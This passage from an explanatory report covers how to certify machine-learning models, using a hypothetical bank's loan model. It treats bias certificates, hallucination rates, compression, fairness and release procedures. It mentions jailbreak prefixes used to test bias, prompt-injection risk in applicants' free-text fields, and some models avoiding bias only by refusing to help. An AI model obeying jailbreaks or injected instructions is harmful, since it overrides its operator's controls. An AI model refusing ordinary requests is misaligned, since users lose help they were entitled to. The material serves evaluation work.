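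Steering is therefore better for finding possible bias than for certifying its absence. If it reveals a strong dependence on gender, the bank should look for realistic applications in which that dependence changes decisions, and apply its tolerance to those.

### Statistical certificates of bias

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues certify the probability that a model's answers to a set of prompts are unbiased when the prompts differ only in the group they mention. They put the same random text in front of each prompt and pass the answers to a program that detects bias. Repeating this 50 times gives a 95% confidence interval for the probability of unbiased answers.

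The random text was either a meaningless string of tokens or a scrambled mixture of jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get around a model's safety training. The table shows intervals averaged over 250 pairs of prompts about men and women in various professions.

| Model | Meaningless text | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92–100% | 44–67% |
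| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93–100% | 92–100% |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking. Fifty samples can't support a strong certificate, because even if all 50 sets of answers are unbiased, the lower limit is only 93%. Raising it to 99% would take 368 samples with no failures, which is feasible since 50 samples took only one or two minutes.

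The bias detector is a larger source of error, because it agreed with human judgment in only 76% of cases. If the same error rate applied here and every disagreement were a bias that the detector missed, a certified rate of 93% could mean a true rate as low as 69%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to certify models with imperfect judges by using a set of answers that people have labeled. The certificate then depends on those labels, including any bias in them. Refusals are a separate problem, because GPT-4, Claude and Llama often avoided bias only by declining to help. A model that refused every request would get a perfect certificate, so the bank should also require a minimum share of useful answers.

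A certificate of this kind depends on the prompts sampled. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for defining populations of prompts, so that others can inspect and change them. They certify, with 95% confidence, that the small model Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email information with a probability of at least 24% under prompts designed to extract it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) warns that a poor program for paraphrasing prompts can produce a sensitivity certificate that is mathematically correct but misleading.

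### How often do models guess?

Calibration and coverage are easy to test when the answer is "repay" or "default". For open questions, it is simpler to test whether a model declines the questions it can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. It takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It calls this share the "hallucination rate", and the published rates vary widely between models.

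The rate doesn't show how often a user will get a wrong answer, because it leaves out the questions the model answers correctly. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 60% of the rest instead of declining, while another answers 40% correctly and gives wrong answers to 10% of the rest. Both give wrong answers to 6% of all questions. A model that always declined would have a rate of zero. A requirement should therefore limit wrong answers as a share of all questions and also set a minimum for correct ones. Neither figure measures calibration, because the test doesn't compare a model's stated probabilities with outcomes.

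### Can finite tests certify a general-purpose model?

The British research funding agency ARIA runs a program based on the view that these checks can't work on large language models. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argues that a test can reveal a safety problem, but that finding none is very little evidence that the model is safe on prompts outside the test. Users can also build a model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than anyone can test, including the expert attackers known as red teams.

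Dalrymple would prefer a limit on the probability of harm that holds across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Under this proposal, AI systems would help experts build a mathematical model of an AI's surroundings, define safety within that model, and produce proofs that a separate program can check. A "gatekeeper" would then keep the AI within the proven limits. Dalrymple acknowledges that many people consider this impossible or impractical. The proofs would also be only as reliable as the model, which people would have to audit.

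The argument is too strong if it covers tests on random samples from a defined population. If 299 random loan applications produce no failures, the bank can make a claim about millions of applications it hasn't tested. But the argument does apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can define the population of its future prompts, and users who want a harmful answer will search for a prompt that works.

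This is a good reason to certify one defined use at a time. ARIA's program itself plans demonstrations in narrow areas such as balancing electricity grids. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, show how to keep a language model on one subject whatever the prompt. They train a small second model, the guide, only on text about that subject. The main model proposes an answer, and the system compares the probabilities that the two models give to it. If the main model's probability is too high relative to the guide's, the system rejects the answer and tries again, up to T times. For any answer y with N tokens, the probability that the system returns it is at most

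2^(kN) × T × G(y)

where k sets how strict the comparison is and G(y) is the guide's probability for the answer. The guide never sees the prompt, so an attacker can't influence G(y). Suppose the guide gives each token of a ten-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and T = 1, the limit is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, for every possible prompt.

That limit applies to one exact sequence of words, and there are a huge number of ways to give advice on tax fraud. Emde, Paren and colleagues acknowledge that they can't in practice add up the limits for all forbidden answers, so they certify the worst case on a finite list. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer from the list a year. But if each of 1,000 answers on the list had that limit, the guarantee would allow about 315 forbidden answers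 a year. The method also doesn't check whether answers on the permitted subject are correct or fair.

The bank's use is narrow enough for most of the earlier checks to work. The bank can fix the wording of the prompt, fill in income and debts from verified records, and allow only the answers "good risk" and "bad risk". It can use the probabilities of those two answers as a score and test that score for calibration and disparities on past loans, much as it would test the original model. If applicants can also write a statement in their own words, the bank has to test that field against deliberate attacks, because an applicant could use it to give the model instructions.

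## Does a certificate still hold after retraining, compression or a change of users?

Suppose the imaginary bank certifies its loan model in January. It retrains the model on newer loans in March, compresses it in June to save computing time, and attracts younger applicants with an advertising campaign in September. Retraining and compression both change the parameters, so strictly speaking the January certificate no longer applies. The campaign doesn't change the model, but the applicants may no longer resemble those in the test data. The bank needs to know how much its results could have changed and which tests to repeat.

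### Retraining

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and ten to recognize frost in photographs of Mars. Within each task, the networks differed only in their seeds. They were about equally accurate, because training stopped once a network reached a set test accuracy, 99.4% for digits and 84% for frost. Le and Cao then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network in a task, allowing five minutes per image to prove that no change of up to ε per pixel could alter the network's decision.

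| Images | ε | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.06 percentage points. But their certified share at ε = 0.007 varied widely, from 25% at one standard deviation below the average to 83% at one standard deviation above it.

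Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. The largest gains ranged from 2 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The spread for digits is clearly larger than any of these gains. The largest spread for Mars, 11.8 points, is significantly above the second-largest gain (8.5 points) but not significantly above the largest (9.85 points).

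The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, while the 11 papers cover networks designed or trained for certification, whose results may vary less. The 11.8 points is also the highest of six values for Mars; the others are between 4.9 and 6.3. If every network had a 50% chance of certifying each of 100 images, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 5 points. Even so, a standard deviation of 6 points is a problem for researchers who train each method once, because the difference between two equally good methods would then have a standard deviation of √2 × 6, or about 8.5 points.

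Le and Cao tested whether seeds that did well on some images also did well on others by splitting the 100 images into halves and correlating the networks' results on the two halves. For digits the correlation was at least 0.97. For Mars it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, although with ten networks a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. They advise against simply picking the best seed. For a certificate that covers one fixed network, picking the best seems acceptable if the certifier then measures that network on images that weren't used to choose it. But the result is little evidence of how the next network the bank trains will perform.

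### Compression

Developers compress a model by quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits, or by pruning, which removes weights or whole layers. According to *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026), quantization does not change a decision if every score moves by less than half the margin, which is the top class's lead over the next class. For example, if the margin is 1.2, the decision stays the same as long as every score moves by less than 0.6.

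A certified radius can also shrink without being lost. In the earlier example with a margin of 1.2 and L = 1, the radius was 0.85. If compression moves each score by at most 0.1, the margin can shrink by up to 0.2, which leaves a radius of 1.0/√2, or 0.71. The 0.1 limit has to hold everywhere near the input, which measuring a few test cases can't establish.

In practice the loss can be much larger. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) compressed networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Their own method, CACTUS, prepares a network for compression by training it against the most harmful small changes to its weights and inputs.

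| Training | Precision | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard certified training | Original | 79.2% | 62.8% |
| Standard certified training | 16-bit | 67.2% | 31.3% |
| Standard certified training | 8-bit | 68.3% | 17.9% |
| CACTUS | Original | 75.8% | 60.7% |
| CACTUS | 16-bit | 74.7% | 58.3% |
| CACTUS | 8-bit | 71.2% | 58.3% |

Many developers treat 16 bits as full quality, so a 12-point loss of clean accuracy is surprising, and the way the networks were converted may explain part of it. Even so, checking only clean accuracy would have missed the larger loss in the 8-bit version of the standard network, whose certified accuracy fell by 45 points while its clean accuracy fell by 11.

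Results from attack tests are more mixed. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes earlier work in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than the originals, but that work tried only existing attacks. Rounding can hide the gradients that attacks follow, as in the example of the bank rounding debts to the nearest €100. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that low-bit image classifiers resisted weak attacks better but lost accuracy faster as the attacks grew stronger.

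Pruning can help or harm robustness. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning alone never lowers certified robustness for the control policies it studies, but in its experiments, robustness for one simulated walking robot fell sharply once pruning passed 50%. Developers usually retrain a pruned network to recover its accuracy, and *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that this retraining made robustness deteriorate much faster than ordinary accuracy.

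### Fairness and calibration after compression

An average can improve while one group's results get worse. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from the part of a speech recognition system that processes sound. They measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong.

| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap (points) |
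|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 |

The smallest cut looks like an improvement unless someone checks the results for each group. Kolluri and colleagues retrained a connecting part of the system after every cut and used only one seed, so the 0.9-point rise in the error rate for Black speakers could partly reflect luck in training. It is harder to explain by luck why the gap grew to 24.5 points. The ratio between the two groups' error rates stayed close to 2 throughout, so a tolerance set as a ratio would not have detected the widening gap.

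For language models, the number of bits is a poor guide to how much quantization harms fairness. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a demographic parity gap of 6.1 points for one Llama model. Two 4-bit versions had gaps of 0.4 and 0.2 points, while one 8-bit version had a gap of 13.8. At a 5-point tolerance, both 4-bit versions would pass, but the original and that 8-bit version would fail. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found that a compressed model can keep its general performance and still become less fair. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 3 points on the MMLU exam but 22 points on BBQ, a test of social bias.

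Compression can also improve calibration. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested models that match images with text. Calibration error fell in nearly 40% of the 8-bit runs. Models trained on carefully selected data often improved, while those trained on noisy web data tended to get worse. Adjusting a single number that scales the compressed models' confidence brought their average error down to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for uncompressed models without that adjustment. The adjustment, rather than quantization, may therefore explain the difference. Either way, the bank should recalibrate a compressed model before testing it.

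In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found no consistent direction of change in eight small models after quantization. Of 80 changes in calibration error, 11 were distinguishable from zero, and six of those were improvements. The largest loss, 15.4 points, occurred because a model that could barely do the task went from answering "yes" 58% of the time to 19%.

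They also found that one common 8-bit method can give different answers depending on which questions the computer processes together. Rearranging these batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of answers, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. In two of the six models tested, rearranging the batches changed more answers than quantization had. If the bank used this method, the decision on one application could depend on which others were processed with it. A certificate for such a model should specify the batches, or require the bank to process each application alone in a fixed format.

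### When rounding invalidates a proof

Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but a computer's result can depend on the precision and order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 32-bit format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. They prove that a verifier that is right about a network in exact arithmetic can still be wrong about the deployed version. Moving a certified model to a new processor can therefore undermine the proof even if the weights don't change.

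For honestly trained networks, the practical risk seems small at 32 bits. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from a certifier whose own calculations are exact. The search found them only at radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less. At the intended radii of 0.14 to 0.3, it found none for any test image.

The risk is much greater if the supplier is dishonest. Murray altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but magnify rounding errors. The altered CIFAR-10 network lost less than two points of accuracy, yet at least 7.9% of its certificates were false.

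To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius and requires a margin that also covers this. The share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.4% to 95.3% for digits and from 36.0% to 27.5% for CIFAR-10. At 16 bits the method certified nothing. The 16-bit networks may still be robust, but a company that certified a model at 32 bits and deployed it at 16 would no longer have proof that it is robust.

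### New users

When the users change, the certifier can estimate how badly the model would perform on the least favorable mix of people already in the test data. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) look for the subgroup of a given size with the highest expected error. They choose people by their characteristics, because choosing them by the model's errors would only collect its mistakes. Repeating this for smaller and smaller subgroups produces a curve of the highest expected error at each size.

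In the earlier loan example, 20% of applicants had short credit histories, and the model misjudged 20% of them and 5% of the others. The worst subgroup includes everyone with a short history and fills the remaining places with other applicants:

| Size of subgroup | Share with short histories | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% | 8.75% |
| 60% | 33% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 12.5% |
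| 20% | 100% | 20% |

If the bank tolerates an error rate of 10%, the breakdown value is a subgroup of 60% of applicants. The model meets the requirement as long as no kind of applicant becomes more than 1/0.6 (about 1.7) times as common.

The analyst can also hold some characteristics fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues studied how a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, would perform if doctors ordered a laboratory test more or less often. They kept the mix of ages and illnesses constant and let only the test orders vary. Without this restriction, the worst subgroup had a very different age distribution, so the result would not have isolated the effect of test ordering.

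The method was checked at a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients instead of 11%. The subgroup with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the original sample. Accuracy at the second hospital was about equal to the worst-case estimate for that subgroup. This is encouraging, but both hospitals belonged to the same network. Accuracy is also a weak measure here. Only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

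The worst case may be absurd, such as doctors testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives this example and limits the size of the shift to exclude such cases. A more basic problem is that reweighting old data can't show what happens in situations the data don't contain. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency department records to predict performance in intensive care, and the loan curve likewise can't account for a recession.

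### When should a model be certified again?

The bank could recertify at fixed intervals, after every change it makes, or when something it monitors leaves the tested range. An annual review is easy to plan, but a problem that begins in February could go unnoticed until January. Recertifying after every change covers compression and new hardware, but it can discourage useful updates and misses a change of users.

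Monitoring works best when the bank knows the breakdown value. If that value is one third, the bank could set an alarm to go off when the share of applicants with short histories passes 30%. With 1,000 applications a month, the alarm would miss a true share of one third only about 1% of the time. The bank can count short histories immediately, while defaults may take a year or more to appear. But this alarm won't detect a recession either, so the bank also has to check outcomes as they arrive.

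The ISO/IEC (2025) draft standard on statistical methods combines these triggers for retesting. After a change of arithmetic or software, developers should check again that the model meets the original thresholds. During use, they must regularly collect representative data and repeat the checks, more often for riskier applications. A model that keeps learning must pass the checks on both old and new data.

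A change doesn't always require repeating every test. Suppose the bank runs its original and compressed models on the same 2,000 applications, 1,000 from each of two groups, and 12 decisions differ. The measured error rate can change by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the gap in approval rates by at most 1.2. If the original model met its limits by more than these margins, the compressed model also meets them on this sample. The comparison doesn't measure resistance to attack, because two models can agree on every ordinary application and differ on altered ones. It doesn't measure calibration either, because probabilities can change without crossing the cutoff.

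### Certifying the training process instead

If the bank retrains its model every month, a certificate for one version may be out of date before the assessor has finished. The bank could instead seek certification of its process for selecting data, training and testing models, and deciding whether to release them. An assessor would then examine the process once, and each new model could go into use after passing the bank's automatic tests.

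Repeated testing also raises the chance that a model will pass when it shouldn't. Suppose a year's twelve models all fall just short of a requirement and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing one. The chance that at least one passes is 46%. To keep that chance at 5% for the whole year, a test that needed 299 applications without a failure would need about 550. The bank would also need fresh test data each time.

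The seed study is the best argument against relying on the process alone. Le and Cao's digit networks came from the same code and data but differed enormously in certified robustness. A certifier could ask the bank to train the model several times, but if all ten of ten runs passed, that would show with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of runs pass. Showing with the same confidence that at least 95% pass would require 59 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only while the training data stayed similar.

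Certifying the process is therefore most useful for deciding who may run the tests and how quickly a new model can go into use. Each model should still pass its own tests for robustness, fairness and calibration before the bank releases it.

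## How would the checks be combined into one release decision?

A bank can't base its release decision on separate passes for robustness, fairness and uncertainty, because a change that improves one often affects the others. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews five properties of models, including these three, and gives examples for every pair in which improving either one harmed the other. The review covers only harmful interactions, so it can't show how common they are, but it does show why every property needs retesting after a change.

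### Robust training and accuracy gaps

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class.

| Error rate | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
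| Under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training improved protection for both classes, but far more for cars. It also widened the gap between the classes' ordinary error rates from 9.5 to 28.7 points.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model separates two classes by one measurement. In the easy class the measurement averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and in the hard class it averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cutoff with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard one. If an attacker can shift any measurement by 1 toward the other class, the best cutoff becomes 0.24, the same as if the averages were −1 and 1. On unaltered data, this cutoff misclassifies 1% of the easy class and 19% of the hard one. Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the error rates widens in general for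 two classes of this kind.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares classes in 22 robust image classifiers. It uses each model's margins to estimate how large a change each class can withstand. The cat class scored lowest in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and two of the five ImageNet models had a class that scored zero. The paper also reports that more robust models have larger gaps between classes.

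That last conclusion is doubtful, because the score also reflects how confident a model is. Two of the CIFAR-10 models have nearly the same robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard, 73.7% and 72.9%, but average scores of 0.11 and 0.49. The first has the smallest gap between classes and the second has the largest, but the second scores higher on every class. A limit on the gap would therefore favor the wrong model. Shah and colleagues also suggest a pass rule that sets a minimum for the worst class, which avoids this problem.

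Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce differences in robustness between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) weighted classes differently in training, but this lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusts the strength of the training attacks for each class and reports 5–10% better accuracy on the worst class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) adds a penalty aimed at the worst class's errors under attack. The same paper cites earlier work in which training against larger perturbations increased the differences between classes, so a stricter robustness requirement could make a fairness requirement harder to meet.

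Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, come closer to the loan model than tests on cats and cars do, because they compare protected groups, men and women. They trained classifiers on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, leaving sex out of the inputs, and attacked six numeric inputs such as age and working hours. The table gives averages over three runs of a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for everyone else. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's rate on unaltered data.

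| Training | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Gap in positive predictions | Gap among high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 8.7 points |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap in average scores | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 points | −8.7 points |

Adversarial training hardly changed either gap. The added limit nearly halved the gap in positive predictions but reversed the gap among high earners, so the network recognized high-earning women more often than high-earning men. Under attack, the tightest limit cut the gap in positive predictions to 2.9 points, while the gap among high earners reached 22.5 points in women's favor. At a 5-point tolerance, that network would pass demographic parity but badly fail equal opportunity. The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because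 there were only three runs, and the gap among high earners varied by about 5 points between them.

The gap also narrowed mostly because the rate of positive predictions fell by 6.4 points for men, while it rose by only 1.8 points for women. A bank could likewise meet a limit on its approval gap mainly by rejecting more men, so its requirements should include a minimum approval rate for creditworthy applicants.

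Fairness methods can also weaken a model's defenses. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya (2025) studied methods that look for underrepresented people in the training data and give them more weight. These methods can't distinguish rare but genuine records from poisoned ones, and in one case they raised the success rate of a poisoning attack from 0% to over 97%. Defenses that delete suspicious records also delete minority records, which in one test lowered performance on minority groups from 55% to 41%.

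### Prediction sets that help some groups more

*With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposed that prediction sets or intervals should have the same coverage for every group, even if this makes them larger for some groups. A larger set shows that the model's predictions are less certain for that group, and should prompt the developer to collect more data.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how prediction sets affect people's decisions. In preregistered trials, 600 participants identified occupations from photos, occupations from biographies, or emotions from voices, some with prediction sets and others without help. The sets usually improved accuracy, but not equally for all groups of people in the photos, texts and recordings. The table shows how much more the sets improved the odds of a correct answer for the group they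 helped most than for the group they helped least.

| Task | One calibration for everyone | Separate calibration for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, by age | 26% | 51% |
| Biographies, by sex | 12% | 33% |
| Voices, by sex | 1% | 28% |

Separate calibration equalizes coverage by enlarging the sets for groups on which the model performs worse. In the photo task, the largest difference in average set size between age groups grew from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing set sizes instead. The pattern appeared in all three tasks, although several results for individual groups were not statistically significant.

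In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with language models to compare five methods, and added a task of predicting people's incomes. Methods with smaller coverage gaps tended to have larger gaps in set size and to help groups less equally. Liu and colleagues recommend sorting the possible answers into clusters of similar difficulty and calibrating each cluster separately, without using anyone's group membership. The two methods from the human trials ranked in the same order with language models as with people, but the sizes of the effects differed. For voices, calibrating each group separately gave a disparity of 79% with a language model and 28% with people. Such simulations can help a certifier choose what to test, but the bank should still test with its own loan officers.

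The loan model has only two answers, so the simplest version of this remedy is to calibrate repaid and defaulted loans separately. If every set contains at least one answer, a gap in average set size is a difference in how often the model returns both. Suppose it returns both for 10% of men and 25% of women. The average set sizes are then 1.10 and 1.25, and the loan officers get no guidance on a quarter of the women. But the bank could equalize set sizes by returning both answers for everyone, or by letting coverage fall for one group. A requirement for equal set sizes should therefore also set a minimum coverage for each group and a maximum share of undecided cases.

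Equal coverage for men and women can also hide differences within smaller groups. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a coverage gap of 16.1 points between men and women in the same occupation. Adjusting the conformal scores cut the worst gap to 9.0 points without retraining the model, and preserved the coverage guarantee for each sex. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) compares coverage among people with the same actual outcome. It finds that equalizing coverage in this way is generally incompatible with equal coverage for whole groups, so someone has to choose which comparison matters, as with approval rates.

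Cresswell's review cites evidence that adversarial training makes these prediction sets larger, even for unaltered inputs. If the bank retrains its model this way after a failed attack test, it should expect more undecided cases and repeat the fairness tests.

### The loan model from first plan to verdict

The following procedure combines methods from separate fields. No regulator prescribes it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The bank's results are invented.

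The bank first defines how the model will be used. It will score personal loans for applicants with incomes between €10,000 and €150,000, and loan officers will handle everyone else. The bank checks incomes against payslips, so it assumes, as before, that applicants can only hide up to €200 of debt and overstate their time in their current job by up to six months.

Next, the bank uses Morris screening on its development data to choose which inputs to study more closely. Suppose it then finds that postcode accounts for much of the disparity between ethnic groups but adds little accuracy. It removes postcode, retrains the model and repeats all its own tests. It also checks that more debt never lowers the predicted risk. Screening can miss rare faults, so the model still undergoes every later test, even after a good result here.

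Before anyone sees the final test data, the bank and the certifier agree on a written plan that states the thresholds, sample sizes, subgroups to examine and the restrictions on use that would be acceptable if the model fails for some applicants. As Anisetti and colleagues argue, a robustness requirement must specify how testers create the altered inputs. Here, they try all 1,407 permitted versions of each application. The plan also sets the sensitivity parameters. In the earlier recheck of repayment records, the error rate was below about 1.9%, so every finding that uses those records must still hold if 1.9% of them are wrong.

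The bank then freezes the model. The certifier computes a fingerprint of the parameters, the data preparation and the 10% cutoff, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters any of them. The certifier opens the sealed data only after that. These data contain 10,000 past applications, half from men and half from women. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the measurement and the second is the upper 95% confidence limit.

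| Requirement | Maximum allowed | Long credit histories (8,000) | Short credit histories (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who could reverse their decision by falsifying | 3% | 2.0%; 2.3% | 2.0%; 2.5% |
| Approval gap between men and women | 5 points | 2.0; 3.8 | 2.0; 5.5 |
| Default rate of approved applicants above the predicted rate | 3 points | 0.3; 0.8 | 6.0; 8.0 |

The model passes all three tests for applicants with long histories, but only the first for those with short histories. For the short-history group, there is too little data to tell whether the model passes the approval-gap test, and the model clearly underestimates defaults. It predicted that 6% of the 700 approved applicants in this group would default, and 12% did. A test on all approved applicants together would not have revealed this, because overall defaults exceeded the prediction by only 1.0 percentage point,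 with an upper limit of 1.5.

The certifier next calculates breakdown values. Among the 5,200 approved applicants with long histories, 250 defaulted. If another 110 had defaulted but appeared in the records as repaid, the upper limit would exceed the 3 points allowed. The breakdown value is therefore 2.1% of the records, just above the 1.9% that the plan requires. The certifier also repeats the attack test with larger falsifications. If the model fails once applicants can hide €300 of debt, the certifier should record this in the certificate, because the bank might later relax its credit checks.

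The certifier approves a restricted release, in which the model may score applicants with long histories and loan officers decide the other cases. If the model had failed for long histories too, the certifier would have refused the release. The restriction doesn't guarantee fair treatment, because loan officers could treat applicants less equally than the model does. The bank should also measure the approval gap for the whole process, including the officers' decisions.

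The certifier must choose such restrictions in advance, because a search through the results would almost always find some group for which the model seems to work. It should also judge the narrower use, for long histories, first and consider a release for everyone only if the model passes. If each decision has at most a 5% chance of a mistaken pass, the chance of any wrongful release is also at most 5%. A model that is unfit even for the narrower use can be released only if the first decision is a mistaken pass. If the model is fit for the narrower use but not for everyone, only the second decision can lead to a wrongful release.

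### Why every test can run at 5%

If a model must pass every test to be released, each test can be run at the 5% significance level without a correction for multiple tests, for the same reason as in PROSAC. A model that violates the fairness requirement can be released only if it passes the fairness test by mistake, so its chance of release is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle.

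A points system loses this protection, because a model could make up for a failed fairness test with an excellent result on robustness.

A rule that requires a model to pass every test rejects many good models. If each of three independent tests has 80% power, a good model passes all three only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. Here, 80% power means an 80% chance of passing a model that meets the requirement by a large enough margin. If the three tests aren't independent, the figure can be anywhere from 40% to 80%. With ten independent tests, it would be 11%.

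More data can raise the chance that a good model passes every test. For a good model to pass three independent tests 80% of the time, each test needs about 93% power, which takes roughly 56% more data than 80% power would. With ten tests, each needs about 98% power and 2.2 times as much data as it would at 80% power. Because every added requirement increases the data each test needs, the plan should leave out requirements that don't matter for the decision.

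### Repeated attempts

The 5% limit on a bad model's chance of passing applies to one attempt. If a model lies exactly at the threshold of one requirement and easily meets the others, its chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Suppose half the models that banks submit are bad in this way and the other half are good models that pass 51% of the time. With one attempt each, about 9% of the released models are bad. With ten attempts each, 29% are.

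The certifier could allow ten attempts at 0.5% each, though each would need a larger sample. It could instead use 2.5% for the first attempt and halve the rate for each later one, so the total never exceeds 5% however often the bank returns. A small change to the model shouldn't reset the count, or a bank could reset it just by retraining with a new seed.

Each attempt also needs fresh test data, or the bank could gradually tune the model to the sealed set. Gao and colleagues follow good practice by using one part of the data to choose their adjustments, a second to calibrate the prediction sets and a third for a single final evaluation. The bank can test the model on its own data as often as it likes, because this doesn't increase the chance that a bad model passes on data the bank has never seen.

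### Who sets the thresholds and holds the data?

Cresswell advises developers to rank the properties by importance and choose metrics before building a model, and to involve its users and the people it affects. This helps when requirements conflict, but a bank that ranks its own priorities may put profit first. It makes more sense for a regulator to set the maximum disparity and minimum robustness, while the bank decides how much accuracy or profit it will give up to meet them. An independent certifier should set the sensitivity parameters.

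A procedure from Confiance.ai, a French industrial research program, illustrates the risk of leaving such choices open. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe how the engineer responsible for the algorithm alters the test data and compares the model's performance with a fixed tolerance. If the model narrowly misses the tolerance, the engineer can reduce the size of the alterations until it passes. This is a sensible way to find a breakdown value, but reporting the result as a pass at the original level would be misleading. The procedure also lets the engineer measure performance at every level down to almost zero, whatever the tolerance, and a certifier should ask for all of these results.

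Hardly anyone certifies models yet, so there is little direct evidence of how developers would cheat. In the car industry, though, American regulators found in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and fully control their emissions only during them. A bank could similarly submit one model for certification and use another on real applications. To detect this, the certifier can run a random sample of those applications through the certified copy and compare its decisions with the bank's. If 299 sampled decisions all match, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of live decisions differ.

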